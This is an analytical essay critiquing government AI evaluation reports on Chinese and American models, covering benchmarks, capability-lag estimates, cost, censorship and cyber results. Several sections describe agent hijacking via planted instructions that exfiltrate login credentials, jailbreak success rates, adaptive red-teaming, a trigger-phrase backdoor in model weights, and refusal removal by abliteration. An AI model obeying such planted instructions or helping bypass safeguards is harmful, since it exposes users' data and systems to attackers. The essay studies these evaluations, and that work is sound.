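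The rates themselves are more useful. An agent that follows a third of the malicious commands it receives is unfit to read messages from strangers. An agent that follows 4% is much safer, but it would still follow about 40 out of 1,000.

All these figures also depend on the attacks CAISI chose. CAISI has described an earlier experiment with AgentDojo, an open-source testing system from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking, and each test gives the agent tools and a task. Using the same fixed set of attacks on every model makes comparisons fair in one sense, but real attackers adapt to their target.

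CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports results from attackers who do adapt. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, which supports CAISI's decision to compare them. But attacks developed against the stronger models tended to work on the weaker ones, and the reverse was not true. A test built from older or more general attacks could therefore make a strong model look almost immune when a tailored attack would succeed. The low rates for American models are best read as resistance to the attacks in CAISI's set.

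### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak figures are starker. With "a common jailbreaking technique", R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The open-weight objection is weaker here because, according to CAISI's full report, DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, including ones about harmful biology and hacking, while neither the frontier American models nor the open-weight American model did.

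Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". This doesn't contradict CAISI, because a model can resist one well-known technique and be vulnerable to another. The 8% rate applies only to a "common" attack, and an expert one could succeed much more often. American developers have had time to train their models against widely known jailbreaks, and they get private reports from CAISI about new ones. Even so, UK AISI's own attack defeated the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards most of the time in 2024.

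Ticong gives slightly different figures, reporting that DeepSeek's models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and American models in 5% to 12%. Those ranges probably come from a different breakdown of the results, since CAISI's figure for the most secure DeepSeek model is 94%.

Independent researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found much the same. In early 2025 they tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it failed to block any of them, Fortune (2025) reported. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of anything above about 94%. They tested the original R1, while CAISI's headline figure is for its successor, so DeepSeek does not seem to have fixed the problem between the two releases.

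Hartford accepted that the DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to a smaller budget for safety training. That may be right, but CAISI did not test why the models were weak, and the cause makes no difference to a company whose chatbot explains how to write malware. His advice that developers should put a separate filter in front of any model, and not rely on the model's refusals, is more useful. CAISI tested the models without one, so its 94% figure does not apply to a product that has such a filter.

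The number matters less for determined criminals, who can retrain an open-weight model anyway. The result mainly concerns ordinary users and the businesses that serve them.

### Backdoors and data sent abroad

Many readers of the release would have understood "security" differently. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China. In June, Commerce told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Lutnick about allegations that DeepSeek shared users' information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Someone who knew this could easily take a government finding of "security shortcomings" as confirmation that DeepSeek was spying.

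None of the release's findings concerns spying by DeepSeek, although readers could misread the statement that hijacked agents "exfiltrated user login credentials" as such a finding. In that test, the credentials go to an outside attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's data, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Any attacker could exploit this weakness, including Chinese intelligence.

CAISI ran the weights itself, so it could not have observed data going to DeepSeek's servers in these tests. Hartford rightly separates three ways of "using DeepSeek". People who use the company's app or paid interface send their prompts to China, people who run the downloaded weights send them nowhere, and people who use another company's copy have to trust that company. CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak results are relevant to all three, because the model is the same. The concern about data raised in the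 congressional documents applies only to the app and the paid interface.

Hartford states that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in the weights, which is consistent with the published findings. But the essay goes too far in treating the matter as settled by a test that readers can do at home, which is to run the model and watch for network traffic. That test would detect a program that sends data over the network, but a backdoor in the weights could instead make the model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, which would produce no traffic. Tests for hijacking and jailbreaks would probably miss it too. CAISI's report is therefore weak evidence for or against backdoors, and saying so in the release would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

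The report's defenders blurred the same distinction. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push party narratives, and spreading fast. CAISI had results supporting each point for DeepSeek's models. Kaushik then called the situation "like Huawei on steroids". The American case against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks, was largely about the possibility that Beijing could gain hidden access, which CAISI's findings do not address.

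### "Four times as many" party narratives

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In the heading above this finding, CAISI wrote that the models "advance" such narratives. "Advance" is stronger than "echoed," which describes an output, because it suggests a purpose that no test of outputs could establish.

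The test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which CAISI asked in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. In its December report, CAISI defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. On that definition, if a question had four talking points and a reply repeated one of them, the question would score 25%. A model that declined to discuss a subject would score zero unless CAISI also counted refusals, so the measure may miss the most obvious kind of censorship.

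Ticong gives the rates for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate is therefore about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese. CAISI's "four times" figure covers the DeepSeek models together. R1-0528 probably raised that figure, since CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

The language of the questions matters a great deal to an American official. With 190 questions, the standard error of the difference between 5% and 2% could be as much as 1.9 points, so the three-point gap in English may be partly luck. The gap in Chinese, nine points or more, is too large to be explained that way. V3.1 also avoided about 95% of the talking points in English and 88% in Chinese, which readers can't tell from the phrase "four times as many". This is a minor problem for a company that wants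 a model to write software in English, but it could be a serious one for a newspaper or school serving Chinese speakers.

Hartford correctly objected that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The AI Action Plan's request covered only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI did use the American models as a baseline, and their rate of 2% to 3% shows that models not subject to Chinese censorship also sometimes repeat these claims. But the finding that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing's account of Taiwan is not evidence of how any model describes, for example, the Iraq war.

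### Downloads "up nearly 1,000%"

CAISI says in the release's summary that DeepSeek lags behind in adoption. In the detailed finding on adoption, it reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models have risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but it does not compare DeepSeek with American models. The increase brings downloads to nearly eleven times the original number, which CAISI does not state in the release.

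Measuring from January makes growth look larger, because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, late that month. According to Lambert and Brand, the graph in the full report shows cumulative downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A cumulative total can only rise. If a company had one million downloads by the end of January and then a steady 1.25 million a month, its total would be up 1,000% by the end of September, with no growth in monthly downloads after February.

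Lambert and Brand keep their own count of downloads, and their numbers were very different from CAISI's. They explained that CAISI's graph put OpenAI far ahead of everyone because it included GPT-2, a model from before ChatGPT that few people would choose for new work. They count only language models released since ChatGPT, leave out compressed copies, and remove days on which a single model's downloads jump suspiciously by ten million or more. Hugging Face's own figures differ from both. None of these methods is obviously correct, but a ranking that puts OpenAI first because of GPT-2 is a poor guide to which companies' models people were adopting in 2025.

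Other evidence shows DeepSeek ahead in queries but behind in downloads. Ticong reports from the evaluation that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. But CAISI wrote in December that Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads after a month were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's at the same age, so people had downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the first month. The release should at least have named the measure of adoption on which it said DeepSeek's models "lag behind," particularly because it warned of the "rapid rise" of Chinese models a few lines later.

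### What happened to the 2024 disclaimer

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI said that their scores could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities". In September 2025, US AISI's successor, CAISI, opened its press release on DeepSeek with a comparison of capabilities.

Better methods justify part of the change. The gap on Cybench is several times larger than any gap in the American cyber results of 2024, and SWE-bench Verified has hundreds of tasks, whereas the British software tests had six or seven families of tasks. CAISI also seems to have improved on the message limits that the institutes used to limit effort in 2024. A later CAISI evaluation limits agents by "weighted tokens" and refers readers to an appendix of the DeepSeek report for the definition, so CAISI had a finer measure by September 2025. With these improvements, CAISI could reasonably say that GPT-5 was ahead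 of V3.1 in cyber tasks, and a disclaimer should not have prevented it from saying so.

But some of the 2024 reasons for caution still applied. The institutes had warned that agents tuned for one model could produce "arbitrary performance differences" when used with another, and Lambert and Brand's complaint about the harness describes a version of this problem.

CAISI's treatment of the American models suggests that the new mandate mattered more than improved measurement. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. That 26.6-point gap is nearly four times Opus 4's lead over V3.1. By the standard it applied to DeepSeek, CAISI could have announced that Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI in cyber tasks. Instead it wrote of "the best U.S. model" and "one U.S. reference model", and readers had to check the tables to learn which company's model scored higher. NIST was still reluctant to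 rank one American company's product above another's. Improved measurement would have supported both comparisons equally well, so it cannot explain why CAISI put only the comparison between countries in the release.

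## CAISI reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI published its next evaluation of a Chinese model on 12 December 2025, ten weeks after the DeepSeek report. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released with open weights on 6 November. The evaluation was a short web page with one table, one chart and no quotation from the commerce secretary. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, "though it still lags behind leading U.S. models", and wrote that the release "signals growing depth" in China's AI sector. Eight benchmark scores for one model can't establish growing depth on their own, but they put a second Chinese company slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

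### "Only a modest improvement"

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 across all domains, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning". That is fair on average, since K2 Thinking scored a mean of 4.3 percentage points higher across the eight benchmarks, but the gains were very uneven. Both models scored 40.0 on the Cybench security puzzles, while on CVE-Bench V3.1 scored 36.7 and K2 Thinking scored 50.5.

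The words "in particular" are more likely to mislead. CAISI's table shows the largest gains in cyber and mathematics, at about seven points each, compared with two in science and general knowledge and one in software engineering. Most readers would take the wording to mean that the gains in cyber and mathematics were especially small. CAISI may have meant that the modest improvement came mainly in those two subjects.

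The word "modest" is still defensible for cyber, because CVE-Bench has so few tasks that the whole rise amounts to about two of them. It is harder to defend for mathematics. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 competition problems, K2 Thinking got 6.9% wrong, half of V3.1's 13.8%. K2 Thinking also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on that test, 93.1% to 91.8%, a lead of less than one problem.

The text of CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking compares the model with named American models only on cyber and software tasks, where it scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all three benchmarks. The text doesn't mention that K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and on the GPQA science questions. CAISI also credited K2 Thinking with improving on the previous best open-weight models. It did so on seven of the eight benchmarks, but OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 9.5 points higher on Cybench. The table has no error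 bars to help readers decide which of these differences to take seriously.

The censorship finding is better supported. K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked its questions in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. CAISI called the model "highly censored in Chinese" and "relatively uncensored" in English, so a buyer could see that the result depended on the language. CAISI also warned in the caption that it had enlarged the question set since September, so the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

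### How CAISI arrived at "about 8 months"

On 1 May 2026, about a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of the model. CAISI still uses the word "lag" but now quantifies it, putting V4's capabilities behind the frontier "by about 8 months". That figure is much easier to repeat in a hearing than nine test scores, so it matters how CAISI produced it.

The method comes from school and psychological testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

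p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% the further ability exceeds difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results, which in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A task is rated difficult if even strong models tend to fail it, not because anyone assigned it a difficulty beforehand.

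CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of questions would not outweigh one with 30. It then put the models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, plotted them against release dates, and fitted one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

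On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and V4 had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were

10^((1260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

times as good. Take a task that V4 solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, and GPT-5.5 should solve the task about 93% of the time. The same gap looks different on other tasks. Where V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, and where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve to about 99%.

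The 14-fold difference does not appear in CAISI's table. Leaving out the mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, the largest difference in the odds is about fivefold, on a set of capture-the-flag challenges (71% against 32%). The difference is smaller partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 solved half the tasks in a benchmark 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, it would score 50%. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would score only about 56%. But the 14-fold figure is only as reliable as the method's assumption that a given difference in ability matters equally on every task.

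With these points, CAISI also published a single overall score for each American company's model, which it had avoided doing in 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 appears in the same table with 999 points, 261 behind GPT-5.5. CAISI did not comment on this comparison in the text.

### What moves the figure

Sampling error in V4's score hardly affects the estimate that it trails the American frontier by eight months. CAISI gives a 95% range of 28 points either side of 800. It also describes V4 as similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier was rising by roughly 54 points a month, and 28 points is about two weeks of progress. This rate is a crude estimate from two models, but even with a better one, sampling error would not reduce the lag to four months.

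The choice of tests could. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6, a model from February, on four of the nine benchmarks in the table, and one point lower on GPQA. Most of its deficit comes from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
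| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 98% | 94% | 96% |

Because the domains are weighted equally and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, it has a fifth of the total weight, three times as much as any one mathematics test. Equal weighting is acceptable but arbitrary. A company that wants a model for mathematics has little reason to consider V4 eight months behind, while one that wants to rewrite software might find it further behind.

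Another weakness of the cyber score, which CAISI marks with three asterisks, is that CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 security puzzles and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest. The 32% score may well be close to the truth, but CAISI does not say how many puzzles V4 attempted. The July report on GLM-5.2 still uses the estimate and prints it without an error bar.

Release dates also affect the measured lag. The May chart includes only publicly released models, so it leaves out any stronger model that an American company hasn't released. If a company holds back a finished model for two months of safety testing, its country's measured lead shrinks by up to two months, although no model's ability has changed. The lag in months also depends on how fast the leading country's models are improving. At 54 points a month, a gap of 460 points is about eight and a half months.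 At twice that rate, the same gap would be just over four months, and China would appear to have halved its lag while remaining just as far behind in ability.

To keep the comparison fair, CAISI sensibly gave every model the same agent software and the same limit on weighted tokens, which is a better limit than the message counts of 2024. The weighted total is all of the model's output, plus 23% of the distinct text it reads and 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats this definition. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 800,000 distinct ones and reread them until the total read reached 20 million would use 784,000 of the 1 million weighted tokens allowed on PortBench.

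CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a mistake in its setup of the model. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so reproducing the score did little to test the agent software. CAISI now noted under the table that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs, tended to be lower than other testers'. Lambert and Brand had criticized the 2025 report for this.

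### DeepSeek's tests and outside estimates

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores indicated that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI compared its own results with DeepSeek's and stated that it had chosen its benchmarks in advance and not on the basis of results. Choosing among the 16 benchmarks by their results could have greatly changed its estimate of how far behind V4 was. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them.

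The chart showing this comparison is less rigorous than the method. Its first panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, and its second shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags", according to the caption. The chart does not show that V4 matched Opus 4.6 on most of CAISI's other tests.

DeepSeek had also made more modest claims for V4 than CAISI's account suggests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire quotes the company's technical paper, which says that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". His colleague Michael Horowitz notes that DeepSeek placed V4 below GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates therefore differed by about two to five months. CAISI compared its conclusion with what DeepSeek's scores implied, but left out DeepSeek's own conclusion.

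Most other estimates are lower than CAISI's, though some go higher. McGuire and a third fellow, Jessica Brandt, both cite a lead of about seven months. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the gap was potentially only three to six months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a forecast that the gap will grow to as much as nine months. These writers may be drawing on some of the same data, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide.

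China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This could be true even with a lag of many months, because a small gap can mean that the models are nearly equal or that the test has become too easy to separate them. V4 was only two points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, because both models were close to full marks, but 39 points behind on the security puzzles.

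The objection to the measure itself is that the lag may be the wrong thing to measure. Horowitz argues in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that competition over adoption matters more, and that a cheap, open model that is good enough can win it without being the best. McGuire takes the gap more seriously and thinks it shows that American export controls are working, although a lag in months cannot separate the effect of chip controls from other differences between the two industries. CAISI does not seem to have answered critics of the measure. In May it promised a fuller account of the method "in the near future", and the July report has a one-page appendix on it.

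### The cost finding reversed

In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the American reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI included this result, which favoured the Chinese company, among its three key findings.

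The presentation is also better. This time CAISI names the American model and explains how it chose it. It removed models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models' overall scores were 749 and 800. Given the printed margins of error, that difference is just short of statistically significant, so "similar capability" is accurate. A buyer also learns more from the range than they would from an average. As in 2025, though, a heading refers to "other models" when the comparison is with only one.

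CAISI's listed prices suggest why the result varied. V4 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for input that the service had already stored, and 23% less for output. V4 would therefore probably be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same files many times, but not for a user who sends one long document and wants a short answer. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison excludes the cost of failed attempts. It also left out PortBench, because the cost method could not handle its scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

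### GLM-5.2 and the three-part layout

CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most carefully worded of the series. CAISI (2026) published a web summary on 17 July and said it completed the work on 8 July. The summary's bullet points match those that open the 21-page report word for word, so an official who read only the web page would get the testers' wording. In 2025, by contrast, the press release was firmer than the report behind it, and in 2024 the posts left out some of the most useful results.

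The title of the GLM-5.2 report uses "assessment" instead of the earlier "evaluation". Each of its four results chapters opens with a three-row table giving CAISI's overall assessment, the results behind it, and whatever Z.ai reported about its own model. Readers can therefore see where CAISI's judgement goes beyond its measurements and whether Z.ai agrees.

In the chapter on overall capabilities, CAISI uses the third row to quote Z.ai's claims that GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model on standard coding tests and falls roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepts the first claim with a "probably". It disputes the second by citing PortBench, on which it measured GLM-5.2 as significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. The scores, 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60% for Opus 4.6 in May, differ by about three standard errors. In the third row of the chapters on cyber, agent security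 and safeguards, CAISI writes only that the developer, which had joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, reported no results.

The report does not give a lag in months. CAISI writes that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Readers can subtract the dates themselves and get about six months and four. But they should not set the six months beside May's eight and conclude that China was catching up, because GLM-5.2 and V4 scored almost the same on the tests that both took:

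| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Approximate standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 7 | not available |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | −2.1 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| GPQA | 91.4 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
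| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

CAISI matched V4 with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Between the two reports, it dropped the abstract reasoning domain, where V4 had trailed badly, and added a new cyber test called ExploitBench, without explaining why. Some of the apparent progress probably comes from this change of tests.

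The July report improves on May's account of the trend. CAISI defines a frontier model as one that beats every earlier model from the same country, starts both trend lines with o1 and its successors, and draws a band around each line to show which other straight lines the data would allow. CAISI could have used those bands to give a range for the lag, such as "five to nine months", but it gave neither a range nor a number.

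### What "probably" means

CAISI uses "probably" for four of its main judgements about GLM-5.2: that it was the most capable open-weight model when it came out, the strongest at coding, the most capable at cyber tasks, and more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI had rarely used such estimative language, which states how sure the writer is of a judgement. Unlike "may pose a risk" in the 2025 report, "probably" means more than an even chance.

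Neither the report nor the web page defines "probably", so readers have to guess how high a probability CAISI meant. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for American intelligence agencies, assigns "probably" to chances between 55% and 80%, and "very likely" to chances between 80% and 95%. CAISI may have had that scale in mind, since the AI Action Plan had given it a role in distributing intelligence on foreign AI. But a reader from a software company could easily take "probably" to mean 90%, and a one-sentence definition would have removed the ambiguity.

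Judging by the table above, the word is about right for the headline claim. GLM-5.2's leads over V4 are all within the usual margins of error, except on the estimated cyber score. The leads in mathematics are even less certain, because CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for those tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. V4's mathematics scores are the same as in May, so it was probably tested without that prompt. CAISI may also have been unsure about open-weight models it hadn't tested.

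The software developer Willison (2026) had already reached the same conclusion as CAISI, also qualified with "probably", on 17 June, the day after the release, in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. His "text-only" is more precise than CAISI's "overall capabilities", which don't cover image input, because GLM-5.2 cannot take images. Zvi Mowshowitz also thought it likely the strongest open model (thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*), but he treated its benchmark scores as an upper limit on its ability, because open models tend to be worse in most other respects than their scores suggest. If he is right, any lag that CAISI calculates from benchmarks is too short.

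The report's cyber results were a useful correction to press coverage. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) had repeated a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding bugs. ExploitBench tests the next step. The model starts with a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and its score depends on how far it gets in exploiting that flaw. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. Both findings could be correct, because finding a flaw and building a working attack are different skills, but "on par" was too broad for a headline.

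CAISI's standard errors for those two scores, about one point each, are too small. They match a calculation that treats some 2,000 results as independent, for example three runs of 41 flaws with 16 points each. But the points for each flaw are successive steps, so a model that fails an early step will usually fail the later ones. If only the 41 flaws count as independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores could be as large as 10 points. A gap of 36 points would still be too large to attribute to chance, but a gap of five or ten points between two other models might not be.

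### Mixed results on safeguards and hijacking

The second headline finding is that GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "is mixed". The 2025 press release gave only unfavourable results on this subject and expressed them as multiples, such as 12 times more likely. The July summary gives two unfavourable results, then a favourable one, then a warning about what such tests can measure.

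One unfavourable result concerns GLM-5.2's willingness to help with attacks on software. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test refusals, which required it to build a working exploit without any mention of a crime. CAISI concluded that the safeguards "do not fully prevent" help with attacks when the request lacks "overtly malicious framing". This result matters more than the refusals because an attacker has no reason to mention his motives.

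The other concerns biology, where GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested agent hijacking with 31 public attacks. It chose the best attack for each kind of task on practice cases, then measured it on new ones. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks aimed at each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The 2025 tests had not shown how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts. The automated test is a first step toward measuring this, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

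CAISI worded this finding at two different strengths. In the chapter on agent security, GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, while in the summary it "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese models that CAISI evaluated. "Potentially" is much weaker than "probably", so the summary is, unusually, more cautious than the chapter. A report that relies on such words should use the same one for the same result.

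In the summary, CAISI describes the safeguard results as a "lower bound", meaning that misuse is at least as easy as the tests suggest and may be much easier. The 2025 release needed this caveat more than any other. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals (abliteration), and CAISI did not test any models altered in this way.

CAISI also states openly that it tested the models under different conditions. It used versions of the leading American models with the outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off for the capability tests and on for the safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 ran without such filters throughout, as it would on a user's own computer. Both choices are reasonable, but the American cyber scores therefore belong to versions that ordinary customers cannot use. A criminal who can't get past the filters might find GLM-5.2 more useful than a stronger American model, and a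 figure for the lag would not reflect this.

### Topics that disappeared

Neither the May report nor the July one mentions censorship, Communist Party talking points or downloads, all of which CAISI had covered in December. The omission of censorship is odd because it was the only subject on which the AI Action Plan had explicitly called for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Khanna complained about the omission to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for censorship. CAISI may have stopped running the test, or run it without publishing the results. Both reports came out while Chris Fall was director, a post he held for about three months, so new management may also explain some of the change in style.

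CAISI used its capability scale once more that July, when its joint report with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed Kimi K3 on the scale using a single benchmark. NIST's news list had no newer assessment of any model in August, and CAISI had stopped publishing by November. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to be the last model CAISI publicly assessed on its own.

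## UK evaluations of 2026 and the joint report on Kimi K3

After 2024, CAISI seems to have published reports only on Chinese models, while UK AISI continued to publish results for American models and named the companies. In spring 2026 it published cyber evaluation results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had tested both models before release, but the results again became public only afterwards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and at first gave it only to a small group of users. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available in ChatGPT later that month.

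### Claude Mythos Preview

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" without specifying the size of the step. The institute was more exact under the title, where it reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks.

The results support that distinction. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attacks take place in cyber ranges, networks of virtual computers that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the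 range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged

(220 − 96) ÷ 7 ≈ 18,

which is not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Most of the improvement was in the best attempts. Someone who saw only the averages would think of a gain of six steps, and someone who saw only the completions would think of a model that takes over networks. UK AISI gave both.

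The institute also stated the limits of its claim next to the claim. It wrote that the range result shows the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. It immediately added that the range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A journalist who copied the paragraph would copy these limits too, which was rarely true of the 2024 posts.

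UK AISI was just as careful in reporting a failure. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial site. The model had got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment, so the institute warned readers not to conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. Later results supported the warning. The institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which by May had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. A score for "Mythos Preview" therefore needs a date, much as the o1 scores did.

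In its May post on the speed of progress, UK AISI explained how to interpret one of its results. If a cyber task takes a human expert 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should complete it four times in five, provided the model has a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the task resembles those in the institute's suite. Readers can see from this wording which conditions the number depends on. In February, the institute had estimated that this task length doubled every 4.7 months, revising its estimate of 8 months from the previous November. The revision raised the implied growth in a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

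Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, but the suite was too easy to show by how much. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The institute wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new trend, and six tasks are too few to support a much stronger claim.

### GPT-5.5

UK AISI described GPT-5.5 as "one of the strongest models we have tested on our cyber tasks" and the second to finish one of its ranges. Accounts of the results differ. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute measured a 66.7% success rate on single attempts at expert tasks, the second-highest of any model, and one completion of The Last Ones in ten attempts. The technology news site The Decoder, in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, cited the institute's own post for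 a rate of 71.4%, ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6%, and two completions. In May, UK AISI reported three completions. Mythos Preview's expert score had been 73% in the April post, so GPT-5.5 moved from second place to first only because its own score rose and Mythos Preview's fell.

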